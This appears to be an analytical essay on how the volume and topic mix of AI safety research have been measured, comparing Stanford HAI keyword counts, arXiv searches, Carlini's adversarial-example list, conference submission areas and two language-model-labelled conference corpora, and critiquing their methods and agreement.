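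The annual AI Index from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) covers only six conferences, but it counts papers on the broader topic of "responsible AI", which includes privacy and fairness. Four of the conferences cover machine learning or AI in general (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and AAAI), and two specialise in ethics and accountability (AIES and FAccT). Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found 1,521 responsible-AI papers in 2025, up 19% from 1,278 in 2024.

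| Category | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security and safety | 162 | 168 | 215 | 285 | 276 | 521 | 641 |
| Fairness and bias | 57 | 98 | 150 | 169 | 212 | 408 | 462 |
| Transparency and explainability | 89 | 134 | 189 | 231 | 393 | 355 | 405 |
| Privacy and data governance | 39 | 124 | 150 | 92 | 213 | 186 | 248 |
| All responsible-AI papers | 329 | 489 | 644 | 696 | 992 | 1,278 | 1,521 |

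A paper can belong to several categories, which is why the columns add up to more than the totals.

Security and safety is the largest of Stanford HAI's four responsible-AI categories, and it gained the most papers in 2025. Stanford HAI also calls it the fastest-growing, but privacy grew by a higher percentage that year (33% against 23%). Since 2019, security and safety has grown the least of the four in percentage terms, roughly quadrupling while fairness grew eightfold. Its share of all responsible-AI papers fell from 49% in 2019 to 28% in 2023, then rose to 42% in 2025.

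The security and safety category nearly doubled in 2024, which is consistent with language models prompting a lot of new work. This growth isn't enough to confirm that, because the category counts papers on jailbreaks together with papers on attacks on image classifiers.

Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) gives the search terms. The security list includes "adversarial attack", "attacks", "red teaming", "safety" and "fraud detection", and the transparency list includes "interpretability", "explainability" and "causality". None of the lists has "jailbreak", "alignment", "reward" or "RLHF". HAI's team checked the matching papers by hand, which removes false matches but cannot add papers that contain none of the search terms. Most jailbreak papers probably mention attacks or safety, but a paper on improving RLHF could easily mention neither. The 2026 edition repeats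 the 2025 edition's category counts for 2019 to 2024, so HAI does not seem to have recounted the older papers with newer terms.

HAI revised its country counts for 2024 without changing the total of 1,278 papers. Its 2025 edition credits the United States with 669 papers and China with 268, while its 2026 edition credits them with 788 and 322. The 2026 edition then reports 394 American and 812 Chinese papers for 2025. This reversal is abrupt, and HAI had just revised both countries' 2024 counts by about a fifth, so it deserves the same suspicion as ETO's American share.

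The two databases differ on whether the field is growing as a share of AI research. ETO's safety articles have grown faster than AI research. HAI puts responsible-AI papers at about 8% of accepted papers at each of the four general conferences and describes that share as flat since 2019. "Flat" is a loose description, because the share at individual conferences has varied widely. Between 2023 and 2024, it fell from 13.8% to 9.0% at NeurIPS and rose from 3.4% to 8.2% at ICML.

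HAI's figures also differ sharply from Silva's. Between 2020 and 2025, the AI Index's count of papers on security and safety rose from 168 to 641, a little under fourfold. Silva's count of safety papers rose from 34 to 1,282, nearly 38-fold. Her use of ten conferences cannot be the main reason for the difference, since her count is a fifth of HAI's for 2020 but double it for 2025. Much of the difference probably comes from older work on attacking image classifiers, which matches HAI's search terms but falls outside Silva's definition of safety.

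## What can arXiv categories, submission areas and search terms show?

arXiv looks like a good place to get yearly counts for single topics such as jailbreaks, which neither ETO nor HAI provides, because so many machine-learning researchers post their papers there and anyone can search the titles and abstracts by date. So far, arXiv searches have produced a running total for adversarial examples and rough yearly counts for RLHF and one branch of interpretability. For jailbreaks, reward learning and safety evaluation, there is no reliable yearly series.

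### One paper, several categories

An author who posts a paper on arXiv gives it one primary category and can cross-list it in others. Six computer-science categories matter most for safety research:

| Category | Subject | Safety work it is likely to contain |
|---|---|---|
| cs.LG | Machine learning | Robustness, reward learning, interpretability |
| cs.CL | Computation and language | Alignment and jailbreaking of language models |
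| cs.CV | Computer vision | Attacks on image classifiers |
| cs.CR | Cryptography and security | Attacks and defences of all kinds |
| cs.AI | Artificial intelligence | Agents, planning, general arguments about safety |
| cs.CY | Computers and society | Governance, ethics, social effects |

None of these is a safety category, so a category can narrow a search but can't pick out the safety papers.

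Cross-listing makes it easy to count a paper more than once. Suppose that 100 jailbreak papers appear in a year. The primary category is cs.CR for 40 of them, cs.CL for 35 and cs.LG for 25, and every paper is cross-listed in the other two. Adding up the three categories gives 300 papers. Counting each paper only under its primary category gives 100, but someone who looks only at cs.CL will then find just 35.

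Papers on the same topic can also have different primary categories. Two early papers on adversarial examples top Toner and Acharya's robustness clusters. The one by Szegedy and colleagues has cs.CV as its primary category, and the one by Goodfellow and colleagues has stat.ML, the machine-learning category of arXiv's statistics section.

A change in the type of model can therefore move work to another category even if its purpose stays the same. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018), a report on a contest in fooling and defending classifiers, calls robustness an important part of AI safety because similar weaknesses could one day let someone take control of a very powerful AI. A researcher could give the same reason for studying jailbreaks, but would probably post the paper in cs.CL or cs.CR.

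In 2021, most adversarial work still used images, even outside computer vision. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) surveyed more than 400 papers published over three years in six leading vision and machine-learning venues, and found that most of those from the machine-learning venues also tested vision models. About 74% of the papers in the machine-learning venues dealt with defences, compared with 40% in the vision venues. If arXiv's categories have a similar split, counting only cs.CV papers would overstate the topic's focus on attacks.

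According to *Position* (2025), a paper on adversarial machine learning, researchers in the field have shifted their focus to language models and other generative models. A count of adversarial papers in cs.CV would show this shift as a decline, although some of the same researchers may be posting in other categories.

### Carlini's list of adversarial-example papers

Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher, kept a list that aimed to include every paper on adversarial examples. In a reading list last updated in November 2019, Carlini (2018) described the full list as having "1000+" papers. The full list had 13,697 entries when updates stopped in September 2025, according to Waseda University's *New pages*, which announced that a research group there would continue it.

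The continuation has 2,806 papers from 15 September 2025 to 1 September 2026, or about 244 a month. Carlini's list grew by at most 12,700 papers in the 70 months between those two totals, an average of about 181 a month. Research on adversarial examples therefore doesn't seem to have dried up when jailbreaks arrived. If its share of safety research has fallen, the likely reason is that other topics grew faster. (The two monthly averages come from different methods, and the first covers nearly six years, so they can't show whether output rose or fell between, say, 2023 and 2025.)

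Waseda University selects papers with a classifier trained on Carlini's entries. The classifier gives extra weight to words that are rare across the collection, calculates a probability for each paper and includes those that score at least 40%. On examples held back from training, it achieved an AUC of 0.998, where 1 would mean that it ranked every adversarial-example paper above every other paper. That is an excellent result, but it measures ranking on older papers. It doesn't show the precision at the 40% cut-off for papers written in 2026, which may use different words.

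The list for August 2026 has 226 papers, and some look out of place. One is about detecting SQL injection, an old attack on databases, and scores 73%. Another is about detecting machine-written text in Hindi, Telugu and Tamil, and scores 71%. The list also includes jailbreak papers, but they tend to score lower than papers on classic topics. All 13 papers that score 98% or more have titles about familiar adversarial work, such as evading malware detectors or misleading a system that reads traffic signs. The first title with the word "jailbreak" scores 89%, and others score 80%, 77% and 69%.

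This mixture makes it hard to measure a shift from image attacks to jailbreaks. The total includes some of the jailbreak papers, and the proportion it includes depends partly on how closely their vocabulary resembles that of older papers. A higher cut-off would remove many of the jailbreak papers and leave most of the image ones.

*AutoAdvExBench* (2025), a test of whether language models can break published defences, provides a second count to compare with Carlini's. It began with 612,495 arXiv papers from a ten-year period. A simple word-based classifier reduced these to just over 10,000 that might be about adversarial examples, and GPT-4o, prompted with a few examples, picked out 1,652 of those that might be about defences.

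At 244 papers a month, Carlini's list would have had about 12,200 entries in March 2025, when *AutoAdvExBench* appeared. The two counts are within roughly a fifth of each other, which is decent agreement for such a loosely defined topic. Neither gives a reliable share of arXiv, though. *AutoAdvExBench* describes its 612,495 papers as almost everything posted in ten years, but arXiv now receives nearly 30,000 submissions a month, so that total is less than two years' worth at the current rate. The collection probably covers only some subjects.

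### Yearly counts from search terms

The essay with the table of 323 dated events also has yearly arXiv counts for 23 research directions. Its author searched titles and abstracts in chosen categories for sets of synonyms, and dated each paper by when it was submitted. In a separate search, the author combined safety-specific phrases from across the field and counted each matching paper once.

| Year | RLHF | Mechanistic interpretability | All safety phrases |
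|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 25 | 69 | 351 |
| 2022 | 43 | 81 | 427 |
| 2023 | 275 | 125 | 890 |
| 2024 | 1,010 | 257 | 2,191 |
| 2025 | 1,777 | 657 | 3,813 |

The RLHF search covered the term "RLHF", reward models, preference optimisation and DPO (direct preference optimisation, which trains on people's preferences without a separate reward model). Its count grew 71-fold in four years. The interpretability search covered mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out the computations inside a network, and two of its techniques, sparse autoencoders and probing. Its count grew 9.5-fold, close to the 10.9-fold growth of the combined safety search.

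The counts of 1,777 RLHF papers and 3,813 safety papers in 2025 come from separate searches, and a paper can match the first without matching the second. Dividing one by the other gives 47%, but that isn't the share of safety papers about RLHF. RLHF and DPO have also become standard ways to fine-tune commercial language models, so many of the 1,777 papers are probably about making models more useful or cheaper to train. The number of RLHF papers has grown, but the count doesn't measure how much of that growth is safety research.

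The counts start low partly because early papers didn't always use the search phrases. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), one of the founding RLHF papers, has none of them in its title, and "DPO" in this sense dates only from 2023. A search for recent terms finds more of the recent work, so it makes an old line of research look newer than it is. Agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealised agents, similarly looks new because it barely appears in the essay's arXiv counts before 2024, although people had been working on it for about a decade.

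Broad terms cause the opposite problem, inflating the count. The author at first searched for the bare word "interpretability", which matched a huge number of general machine learning papers. Dropping the term cut the count severalfold, which could be enough to reverse a ranking of topics by size.

It is easy to see why there is no good series for the other three topics:

- Jailbreak papers may use "red teaming", "adversarial prompt" or "prompt injection" instead, and authors' preferences change. If half of the relevant abstracts contained "jailbreak" in one year and 90% did two years later, the count would rise by 80% with no increase in research.
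- Reward learning has used a long series of names, including inverse reinforcement learning, preference learning and learning from demonstrations. Some of these cover ordinary robotics, as Toner and Acharya found, and the most recent work uses the vocabulary of RLHF.
- Nearly every machine-learning paper evaluates something, so "evaluation" is useless as a search term. "Dangerous capabilities" is more specific but still brings in noise, according to the essay, and it misses tests that go by the name of the danger, such as hacking or deception.

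A project that uses an LLM to classify accepted conference papers also shows an arXiv trend line on its website. The project labels the line experimental and lists extending its analysis to preprints as future work, so the line can't be relied on yet.

### When one keyword replaces another

A change of keyword can look like a change of topic. *Paper Espresso* (Du, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) appeared in about 25% of reinforcement-learning papers in mid-2024 and that GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) "rapidly displaced" it, reaching about 65% by early 2025. These figures alone don't show that researchers gave up on learning from people within a year.

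Paper Espresso takes its papers from a daily feed on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, where users vote for preprints they find notable. The feed covers about 2–3% of arXiv. Du and colleagues show that its monthly volume rises and falls with arXiv's, but this compares only totals, and the proportion of papers on each topic could still be very different. Because the feed depends on votes, it probably overrepresents topics that excite its users.

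Google's Gemini model assigns each paper two or three topics and four to six keywords. Reinforcement learning was a topic of 1,268 papers over 35 months, an average of 36 a month. The monthly number was probably lower in mid-2024, because the topic surged a year later. If there were 20 papers in a month, 25% would be five papers.

The percentages also overlap. Each is the fraction of papers that mention a keyword, and every paper has at least four keywords, so the same paper can count toward both RLHF and GRPO. Du and colleagues' ranking of topics has a similar overlap. They add up the shares of the five largest topics and say that these topics cover over 56% of papers. But they also report 215 papers about both language models and reinforcement learning, two of the five, so the true coverage must be lower.

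The two keywords refer to different parts of training. RLHF means that the reward comes from people's judgements, while GRPO is a method for learning from a reward. In GRPO, the model generates a group of answers to the same question, and training adjusts it towards the answers that score above the group's average. The scores can come from a reward model trained on people's preferences, in which case the researchers are doing RLHF with GRPO, or from a program that checks whether the answer to a maths problem is correct.

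Du and colleagues interpret the change as a move from preferences to checkable answers. They may well be right, because a third keyword, RLVR (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards), also rose. RLVR is a better comparison with RLHF because both terms describe the source of the reward. However, the arXiv count for RLHF and related terms rose by about three-quarters between 2024 and 2025.

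Similarly, Du and colleagues place mechanistic interpretability on a stable "plateau", while the number of papers on it in the arXiv search more than doubled between 2024 and 2025. "Plateau" describes the topic's share of all topic labels in a month, not its number of papers, and they use the category for any topic that fits none of their other four stages.

### The areas that authors choose

Conferences often ask authors to choose a subject area when they submit a paper. These areas exist mainly to organise reviewing, so they aren't necessarily a more reliable guide to topic than keywords, even though authors know what their papers are about. In 2024, FAccT, the conference on fairness and accountability, told authors to choose a primary and a secondary area, which it would use to match papers with reviewers. Counting a paper under both areas would create duplicates, as cross-listing does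 on arXiv. FAccT's list of topics for 2025 includes two close to AI safety, "Technical approaches to AI safety" and "Value alignment and human feedback".

ICLR lists safety in the same item as other subjects. One version of the 2024 call for papers and the 2025 call both list "societal considerations including fairness, safety, privacy", with a separate item for interpreting learned representations. Another version of the 2024 call adds interpretability to the societal item, as does the 2023 home page, *The Eleventh International Conference on Learning Representations*.

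The ICLR home pages for 2024 and 2025 repeat the 2023 text. Comparing the 2023 home page with the usual 2024 call for papers could wrongly suggest that ICLR separated interpretability from safety in 2024, because the two are different kinds of page.

A count by submission area depends on which areas the submission form offers. A dataset of ICLR 2025 submissions on Hugging Face has 21 primary areas. One of them, "foundation or frontier models, including LLMs", has no counterpart in the 2024 call. (Foundation models are large general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots.) An unofficial tally for ICLR 2026 puts 3,962 submissions in that area, about 20% of the total. If the 2024 form followed the 2024 call, the area went from no submissions to about a fifth of the total in two years, but many papers on language models were submitted in 2024 and had to go under other headings.

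The new area still misses a lot of work on these models. PIRA Blog's *What ICLR 2026 Is Really About* (2026) found signs of language models or other foundation models in 2,260 of 5,410 posters, or 41.8%. That is about twice the area's share of submissions, though posters are accepted papers and their mix of topics may differ. Safety papers can also fall outside the obvious areas. Cybench, a safety evaluation that tests language models' hacking abilities and the risks they pose, was listed under "datasets and benchmarks" as its primary area at ICLR 2025.

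Renaming an area can have a similar effect to adding one. Suppose that ICLR had added the word "alignment" to the name of its societal area in 2025. ICLR (2025) reports 11,603 submissions, 4,341 more than the year before, and the other figures in this example are invented. In both years, fairness, safety and privacy papers make up 5% of submissions, and alignment papers make up 4%. In 2024, all the alignment papers go to other areas, such as reinforcement learning. In 2025, three-quarters of them go to the renamed area.

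| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All submissions | 7,262 | 11,603 |
| Fairness, safety and privacy papers | 363 | 580 |
| Alignment papers | 290 | 464 |
| Alignment papers in the societal area | 0 | 348 |
| All papers in the societal area | 363 | 928 |
| The area's share of submissions | 5% | 8% |

The area grows 2.6-fold and its share rises from 5% to 8%, even though each subject makes up the same proportion of researchers' papers in both years. Without the new word, the area would have grown 1.6-fold, like the conference.

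One way to detect this is to look for matching losses in other areas, such as an unexplained fall in reinforcement learning's share in the same year. A more reliable method is to ignore the authors' choices and sort the papers from both years by the same written rule.

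## What do papers accepted at the main conferences show?

Two groups have used a large language model to sort every paper from a set of leading conferences by a written rule. Both found that safety papers made up less than 1% of accepted papers in 2020 and more than 6% in 2025, and that the share jumped between 2023 and 2024. Both also found more safety papers on interpretability than on any other topic.

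One of the two groups reports that adversarial robustness was the largest topic from 2020 to 2022, as the common account suggests. The other reports that interpretability was far ahead in 2020. The difference comes from a few dozen papers, most of which probably involve borderline decisions about what counts as safety.

### Three conferences, 2019 to 2026

An independent team published the longer of the two counts in July 2026. It covers 55,794 papers: everything accepted by ICLR and ICML from 2019 to 2026 and by NeurIPS from 2019 to 2025. A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, read each title and abstract and put the paper in one of four classes:

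- AI safety, meaning work on frontier models (the most capable ones) and on misalignment, where a system pursues goals that people did not intend
- truthfulness, reliability and explainability
- ethics and fairness
- general capabilities

The model then assigned each safety paper to one of 17 subdomains and rated, on a seven-point scale, how central safety is to the paper. It found 2,328 safety papers, or 4.2% of the total.

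| Year | Papers on safety | All accepted papers | Safety's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 26 | 3,669 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

The number of safety papers grew 111-fold between 2019 and 2026, because the conferences accepted 4.4 times as many papers and safety's share of them rose 25-fold. Acceptance rates stayed between 20% and 30% throughout, so looser reviewing doesn't explain the growth of the conferences.

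The missing NeurIPS papers make the 2026 count too low, but they should affect the share much less, because the three conferences have had similar shares of safety papers. If anything, the full-year share may be slightly higher than 8.3%, because safety's share has been rising quickly and NeurIPS takes place in December, months after the other two.

Interpretability is the largest subdomain across all years, with 657 papers. Alignment training has 457, adversarial robustness 298 and red-teaming 286. Evaluations of dangerous capabilities, which get a lot of attention in policy debates, have only 55.

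The early years have little effect on these totals, because 2,113 of the 2,328 papers (91%) date from 2024 to 2026. A topic that made up 60% of safety papers until 2022 and 5% afterwards would account for less than 8% of the total across all years, so it would seem to have always been minor.

The totals show that robustness research continued after it lost its lead. The team found only 114 safety papers of any kind from 2019 to 2022, so at least 184 of the 298 robustness papers came later. Even if all 114 early papers were about robustness, these conferences published more robustness papers per year after 2022 than before.

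The team published its instructions to the model and the model's reasoning for every paper, so anyone can look up a label and dispute it. It adjusted the instructions until the results seemed fair by its own criteria, but its account of the results gives no precision, recall or agreement with human readers. (The team also traced the safety papers to organisations and funders.)

### Ten conferences, 2020 to 2025

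Silva and Oduro reported more about how they checked their labels. They counted papers to test an argument that AI safety, as companies and governments now define it, leaves out harm to Black people. They therefore needed a definition close to the one in use, and took theirs from the safety policies of leading AI developers and from published research agendas. It covers work on understanding, aligning or securing highly capable systems against misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophic risk.

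The 69,290 papers come from ten conferences. Four machine-learning conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and AAAI) published 76.5% of them, three on natural language processing (ACL, EMNLP and NAACL) published 21.1%, and three on ethics and society (FAccT, AIES and EAAMO) published 2.5%. The machine-learning and language conferences published 97.1% of the safety papers.

As in the three-conference count, each paper goes into one of four classes: safety, ethics, reliability and explainability, or general machine learning. Silva gave the classifier rules for papers that could belong to more than one:

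- Interpretability counts as safety if it gives general insight into how models represent things or reason, even if the researchers studied only a toy model. Explanations for people affected by a decision count as ethics.
- Extracting private data from a language model counts as safety, while training models in ways that protect privacy counts as ethics.
- Social bias in a language model counts as ethics, unless the paper treats it mainly as a problem of frontier-model safety.

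The counting rule is generous for interpretability but strict for robustness, where it includes work on language models and agents but not on narrow image models. A 2020 paper that analyzed how a tiny network worked could therefore count as safety, but one that defended an image classifier against attack could not.

DeepSeek V4.1 Flash first assigned every paper to a class. A later version of the model then reread the papers in the safety and ethics classes, with a prompt of about 4,100 words, and classified the concern in each as a side note, a goal equal to others or the main goal. Silva dropped the papers where it was a side note. The model also assigned each remaining safety paper one main subdomain out of 19.

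The number of safety papers grew 38-fold between 2020 and 2025, from 34 to 1,282, while their share of the corpus grew 13-fold, from 0.5% to 6.4%. Ethics papers went through the same two stages, and their share stayed at roughly 5% to 7%. This is evidence that the growth in safety papers is real, because if the model had become more likely to keep recent papers on any topic, the ethics share should have grown too. The comparison doesn't rule out a more specific bias, such as a tendency to classify papers as safety whenever their abstracts mention a language model.

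The 13-fold figure is less certain than the direction of the trend. Silva argues that the two-stage process did not create the growth, because in every year safety's share is about 1.5 to 2 percentage points lower after the second stage than after the first. But that gap is much larger relative to the 0.5% share in 2020 than to the 6.4% share in 2025. It implies that the first stage kept roughly 140 to 170 safety papers for 2020, of which the second stage confirmed 34, and about 1,600 to 1,700 for 2025, of which the second stage confirmed 1,282.

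| | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Share after the first stage (inferred) | 2.0% to 2.5% | 7.9% to 8.4% |
| Share after the second stage | 0.5% | 6.4% |
| Fraction of first-stage papers confirmed (inferred) | 20% to 24% | 76% to 81% |

Safety's share grew three- to fourfold when measured before the second stage. Much of the rest of the 13-fold growth arises because the model classified safety as a side note in most of the early papers and a serious aim in most of the recent ones. Those classifications could well be right, since far more researchers now set out to work on safety. The difference could also arise because the model detects a safety motive more easily in today's vocabulary.

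### How far to trust the labels

Silva used a model from a different family, Google's Gemma 4, to rerun both stages on samples of papers. The table gives the agreement between the models in two forms. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance, so it is 0 if two raters agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 if they always agree.

| Label | Agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Keep (safety or ethics) or drop | 98% | 0.89 |
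| Which of the four classes | 95% | 0.85 |
| Safety or ethics is more than a side note | 85% | 0.46 |
| Subdomain group | 85% | 0.83 |

The label that decides which papers pass the second stage is the least reliable. Its kappa is low partly because 77% of papers pass, so two raters would often agree by chance. It scores 0.79 on another measure that handles imbalanced labels better. Even so, this label removed most of the early safety papers, and the two conference counts disagree on the early papers.

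One of the two authors then labelled all 131 cases in which the models disagreed on a label that mattered to the paper's findings, and sided with the original model in 96 (73%). The results differed a lot by label. The author sided with the original model in 29 of 34 cases about whether a paper's concern was more than a side note, but with Gemma in 18 of 30 cases about whether to keep a paper at the first stage. In all 18, the original model had kept a paper that the author would have dropped, as one would expect from instructions to keep a paper when in doubt.

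These checks can't give precision or recall. The author read only the papers that the two models classified differently, so nobody knows how often they agreed on a wrong classification. Two models trained on much of the same internet text may well make the same mistakes about what "safety" means.

The topic labels were tested even less. The 85% agreement on the subdomain group covers ethics papers as well as safety papers. Silva doesn't report agreement on subdomains within a group, so the boundary between adversarial robustness and red-teaming is untested. She also ran the models at a temperature of 1, which means the same prompt can produce different answers. Random label changes should have little effect on the topic shares among 1,282 papers, but could visibly change them among 34.

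### Similar totals, and why they prove little

The two counts give almost the same shares of safety papers. They also start from nearly the same papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, as adding up those three conferences in Silva's corpus shows:

| Year | Accepted papers in the three-conference count | Papers from the same conferences in the ten-conference corpus | Safety share, three conferences | Safety share, ten conferences |
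|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 3,669 | 3,669 | 0.7% | 0.5% |
| 2021 | 4,674 | 4,376 | 0.7% | 0.7% (2021 and 2022 combined) |
| 2022 | 4,998 | 4,998 | 1.0% | (included above) |
| 2023 | 6,619 | 6,619 | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 8,905 | 8,904 | 4.2% | 4.0% |
| 2025 | 12,249 | 12,319 | 6.1% | 6.4% |

The paper totals match exactly in three of the six years and differ by one in a fourth. The safety shares never differ by more than about a third of a percentage point. The two groups' methods have a lot in common, so this agreement is weaker confirmation than it would be if they had worked independently. Both used a DeepSeek model and four classes with nearly the same names. All 17 of the three-conference team's subdomains also appear among Silva's 19, so the two lists very likely have a common source. Two similar models with similar instructions should produce similar totals, whether or not the instructions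 are good.

A count with a broader definition shows that a matching total can mean little. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) studied how often safety and ethics researchers work together. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, including some workshop papers and demonstrations but no 2025 papers from NeurIPS or ICML. They kept papers that contained at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords, then used a language model to remove the irrelevant ones.

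That left 6,442 papers. Roytburg and Miller classed 2,874 of them as purely about safety because all the keywords these papers matched were on the safety list. Another 609 matched both lists. The purely safety papers are 2.8% of the corpus, close to the 3.1% that Silva found over the same six years.

But the two counts mostly include different papers. Silva matched 4,317 of Roytburg and Miller's papers to her own corpus by title and compared their categories with her first-stage classes. Of the 2,091 papers in their ethics category, 81% were also in her ethics class. Of the 1,882 in their safety category, only 27% were in her safety class. Another 31% were in her reliability class, 32% in general machine learning and 10% in ethics.

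Silva attributes the gap to their broader definition, which includes robustness, uncertainty and formal verification. She also thinks many of the papers in general machine learning use safety words in another sense. For instance, "conservative" reinforcement learning can mean a method that avoids overestimating rewards.

### What the safety papers are about

The two topic lists are easy to compare because they have so many names in common.

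| Subdomain | Three conferences, 2019–2026 | Share | Ten conferences, 2020–2025 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 | 28.2% | 761 | 34.9% |
| Alignment training | 457 | 19.6% | 398 | 18.2% |
| Adversarial robustness | 298 | 12.8% | 127 | 5.8% |
| Red-teaming | 286 | 12.3% | 422 | 19.3% |
| Safeguards | 199 | 8.5% | 124 | 5.7% |
| Scalable oversight | 164 | 7.0% | 113 | 5.2% |
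| Harm and trustworthiness evaluations | no such category | – | 91 | 4.2% |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 55 | 2.4% | 11 | 0.5% |
| Monitoring | 53 | 2.3% | 18 | 0.8% |
| Multi-agent safety | 45 | 1.9% | 19 | 0.9% |
| Scheming and deception | 34 | 1.5% | 14 | 0.6% |
| Agent foundations | 27 | 1.2% | 37 | 1.7% |
| Policy and governance | 26 | 1.1% | 21 | 1.0% |
| Auditing and third-party evaluation | no such category | – | 13 | 0.6% |
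| Five smaller subdomains | 27 | 1.2% | 13 | 0.6% |
| Total | 2,328 | 100% | 2,182 | 100% |

(Scalable oversight is research on supervising systems whose work people can't easily check. The five smaller subdomains are control, strategy and forecasting, model organisms, biorisk and AI welfare.)

The two counts differ most on adversarial robustness and red-teaming. The three-conference team found more than twice as many robustness papers as Silva, while she found about 50% more red-teaming papers than the team did. Together, the two subdomains contain 584 papers in one count and 549 in the other, which is 25% of safety papers in both. The classifiers seem to find similar amounts of research on attacks and defences but label it differently. A jailbreak paper could fit in either subdomain, so the sum is the better figure for comparing the two counts.

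Silva also recorded the methods in each abstract, separately from the topic. She found attack design in 21.4% of safety papers and analysis of the inside of a model in 37.6%. These shares are close to those of her robustness and red-teaming group (25.2%) and her interpretability group (35.7%), which is some evidence that the topic labels reflect what researchers did.

She sums up the change in topics as a move from understanding models to attacking and constraining them. While her interpretability group dropped from 55.9% to 32.5% of safety papers between 2020 and 2025, the combined share of robustness, defence, capability control and threat modelling grew from 18% to 60%. It would be easy to take the second figure as a boom in adversarial robustness, but these group names cover a lot of other work:

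- "Robustness, defense and systemic control" combines adversarial robustness with red-teaming, which has more than three times as many papers.
- "Capability control and unlearning" contains one subdomain, alignment training. RLHF papers that count as safety probably belong here.
- "Threat modeling, elicitation and evaluations" contains safeguards and all the evaluation subdomains, along with small topics such as scheming and control.

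The classifier labels only 127 of the 1,206 papers in these groups over the six years as adversarial robustness. The increase from 18% to 60% therefore comes mostly from papers on training, testing and attacking language models. This increase is also more certain than the fall in interpretability, because the 18% is 6 of 34 papers, with a 95% confidence interval of about 8% to 34%, well below 60%.

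The number of agent foundations papers barely changed, going from 6 to about 8, while the total number of safety papers grew 38-fold. Silva writes that the topic "almost disappeared", but this describes only its share of safety papers, which fell from 17.6% to 0.6%.

Some of the categories match the six topics in the common account better than others. Interpretability has its own category, and jailbreaks fit naturally under red-teaming, but RLHF is grouped with other methods under alignment training. Silva counted 398 alignment-training papers over six years, far fewer than the 1,777 arXiv papers that matched RLHF terms in 2025 alone. Many of those preprints will have gone to other venues or to none, and many may have little to do with safety.

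Neither count has a category for reward specification. The nearest category is scalable oversight, which Silva places in a group called "scalable oversight and value learning" that contains 6% of her safety papers. Her rules would put most of the robotics research that made up much of Toner and Acharya's reward-learning clusters in general machine learning. So neither count can show whether reward learning declined.

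Both counts include very little safety evaluation, but they probably miss much of it. Silva left out the separate tracks for datasets and benchmarks, where researchers often publish new tests for models. The three-conference corpus must leave out nearly all of these papers too, given how closely the yearly totals match. Silva also left out Findings papers, a second tier of accepted papers at the language conferences, so her count misses some language-model research of every kind.

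Even among the papers that remain, the total for evaluation depends on the categories. Silva found only 11 papers on dangerous capabilities, but adding harm evaluations and auditing brings her total to 115, or 5.3% of safety papers. The other team's 55 papers may include some that she would have labelled as harm evaluations, since that team had no such category.

The same caution applies to her finding that control, scheming, dangerous-capability evaluations and biorisk account for 28 papers, or 1.3%. The three-conference count has 101 papers in the same four subdomains, or 4.3%. Timing probably explains part of the difference, because scheming and dangerous-capability evaluations grew from almost nothing during the period, and the three-conference count includes 2026, the year with the most safety papers.

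### Which topic came first?

In 2020, 19 of Silva's 34 safety papers were on interpretability and understanding. Another 6 were on agent foundations, 6 were on robustness, defence, capability control and threat modelling combined, and 3 were on other topics. In the three-conference count, adversarial robustness had the most papers from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability passed it in 2023.

Both descriptions cannot hold for the same papers with the same labels. The three-conference team found 26 safety papers in 2020. If robustness led that year, interpretability had at most 12 of them, since 13 would have been half. At least 7 of Silva's 19 papers must then have come from other conferences or had a different label in the other count. (The team describes 2020–2022 as a block, so it is possible that robustness led over the three years without leading in 2020.)

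Differences in grouping don't explain much of the disagreement. Silva's interpretability group also includes monitoring, but that subdomain has only 18 papers in her whole count and was growing from almost nothing, so few of the 19 are likely to be about monitoring. Combining robustness with red-teaming would widen the disagreement, because it would increase robustness's early lead in the three-conference count.

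The choice of conferences probably matters more. In 2020, Silva's corpus included 3,277 papers from five conferences that the other team left out, and 1,529 of those were from ACL and EMNLP. Language-processing researchers had been studying the internals of their models for some time, and some of this work was in the language-processing cluster that Toner and Acharya left out. Such papers could count under Silva's generous rule for interpretability.

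Her strict rule for robustness pushes the result in the same direction. Most attack research in 2020 used image classifiers, and she assigns that work to reliability. Moving only 14 to 20 of the 6,946 papers accepted that year from reliability to safety would put robustness ahead of interpretability. The exact number depends on how many of the 6 papers in the combined groups were already about robustness. That many papers should be easy to find, since Stanford HAI's keyword search, which picks up attacks on image classifiers, found 168 papers on security and safety for 2020.

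The three-conference team must also have excluded most of that research, because its safety class has only 26 papers on all topics for 2020. Its classifier may just have included a few more robustness papers. Both counts therefore leave out most of the work that the common account says came first, and neither shows how large robustness would have been in 2020 if work on image classifiers had been included.

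Chance adds to the uncertainty. If we treat the 34 papers as a random sample of the safety research that the conferences might have accepted, interpretability's share (19 of 34) has a 95% interval of roughly 39% to 71%. The 2025 share, based on 1,282 papers, has an interval of about 30% to 35%. The fall is probably not due to chance alone, but its size could be anywhere from about 7 to 39 percentage points. Silva marks the shares for any year with fewer than 50 safety papers as unstable. By that standard, the other team's shares for 2019 to 2022 are also unstable, because it found at most 48 safety papers in any of those years.

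These intervals account only for sampling error, and mislabelled papers would add further uncertainty. Relabelling seven papers would be enough to put Silva's combined robustness, control and threat-modelling groups ahead of interpretability in 2020, by 13 papers to 12.

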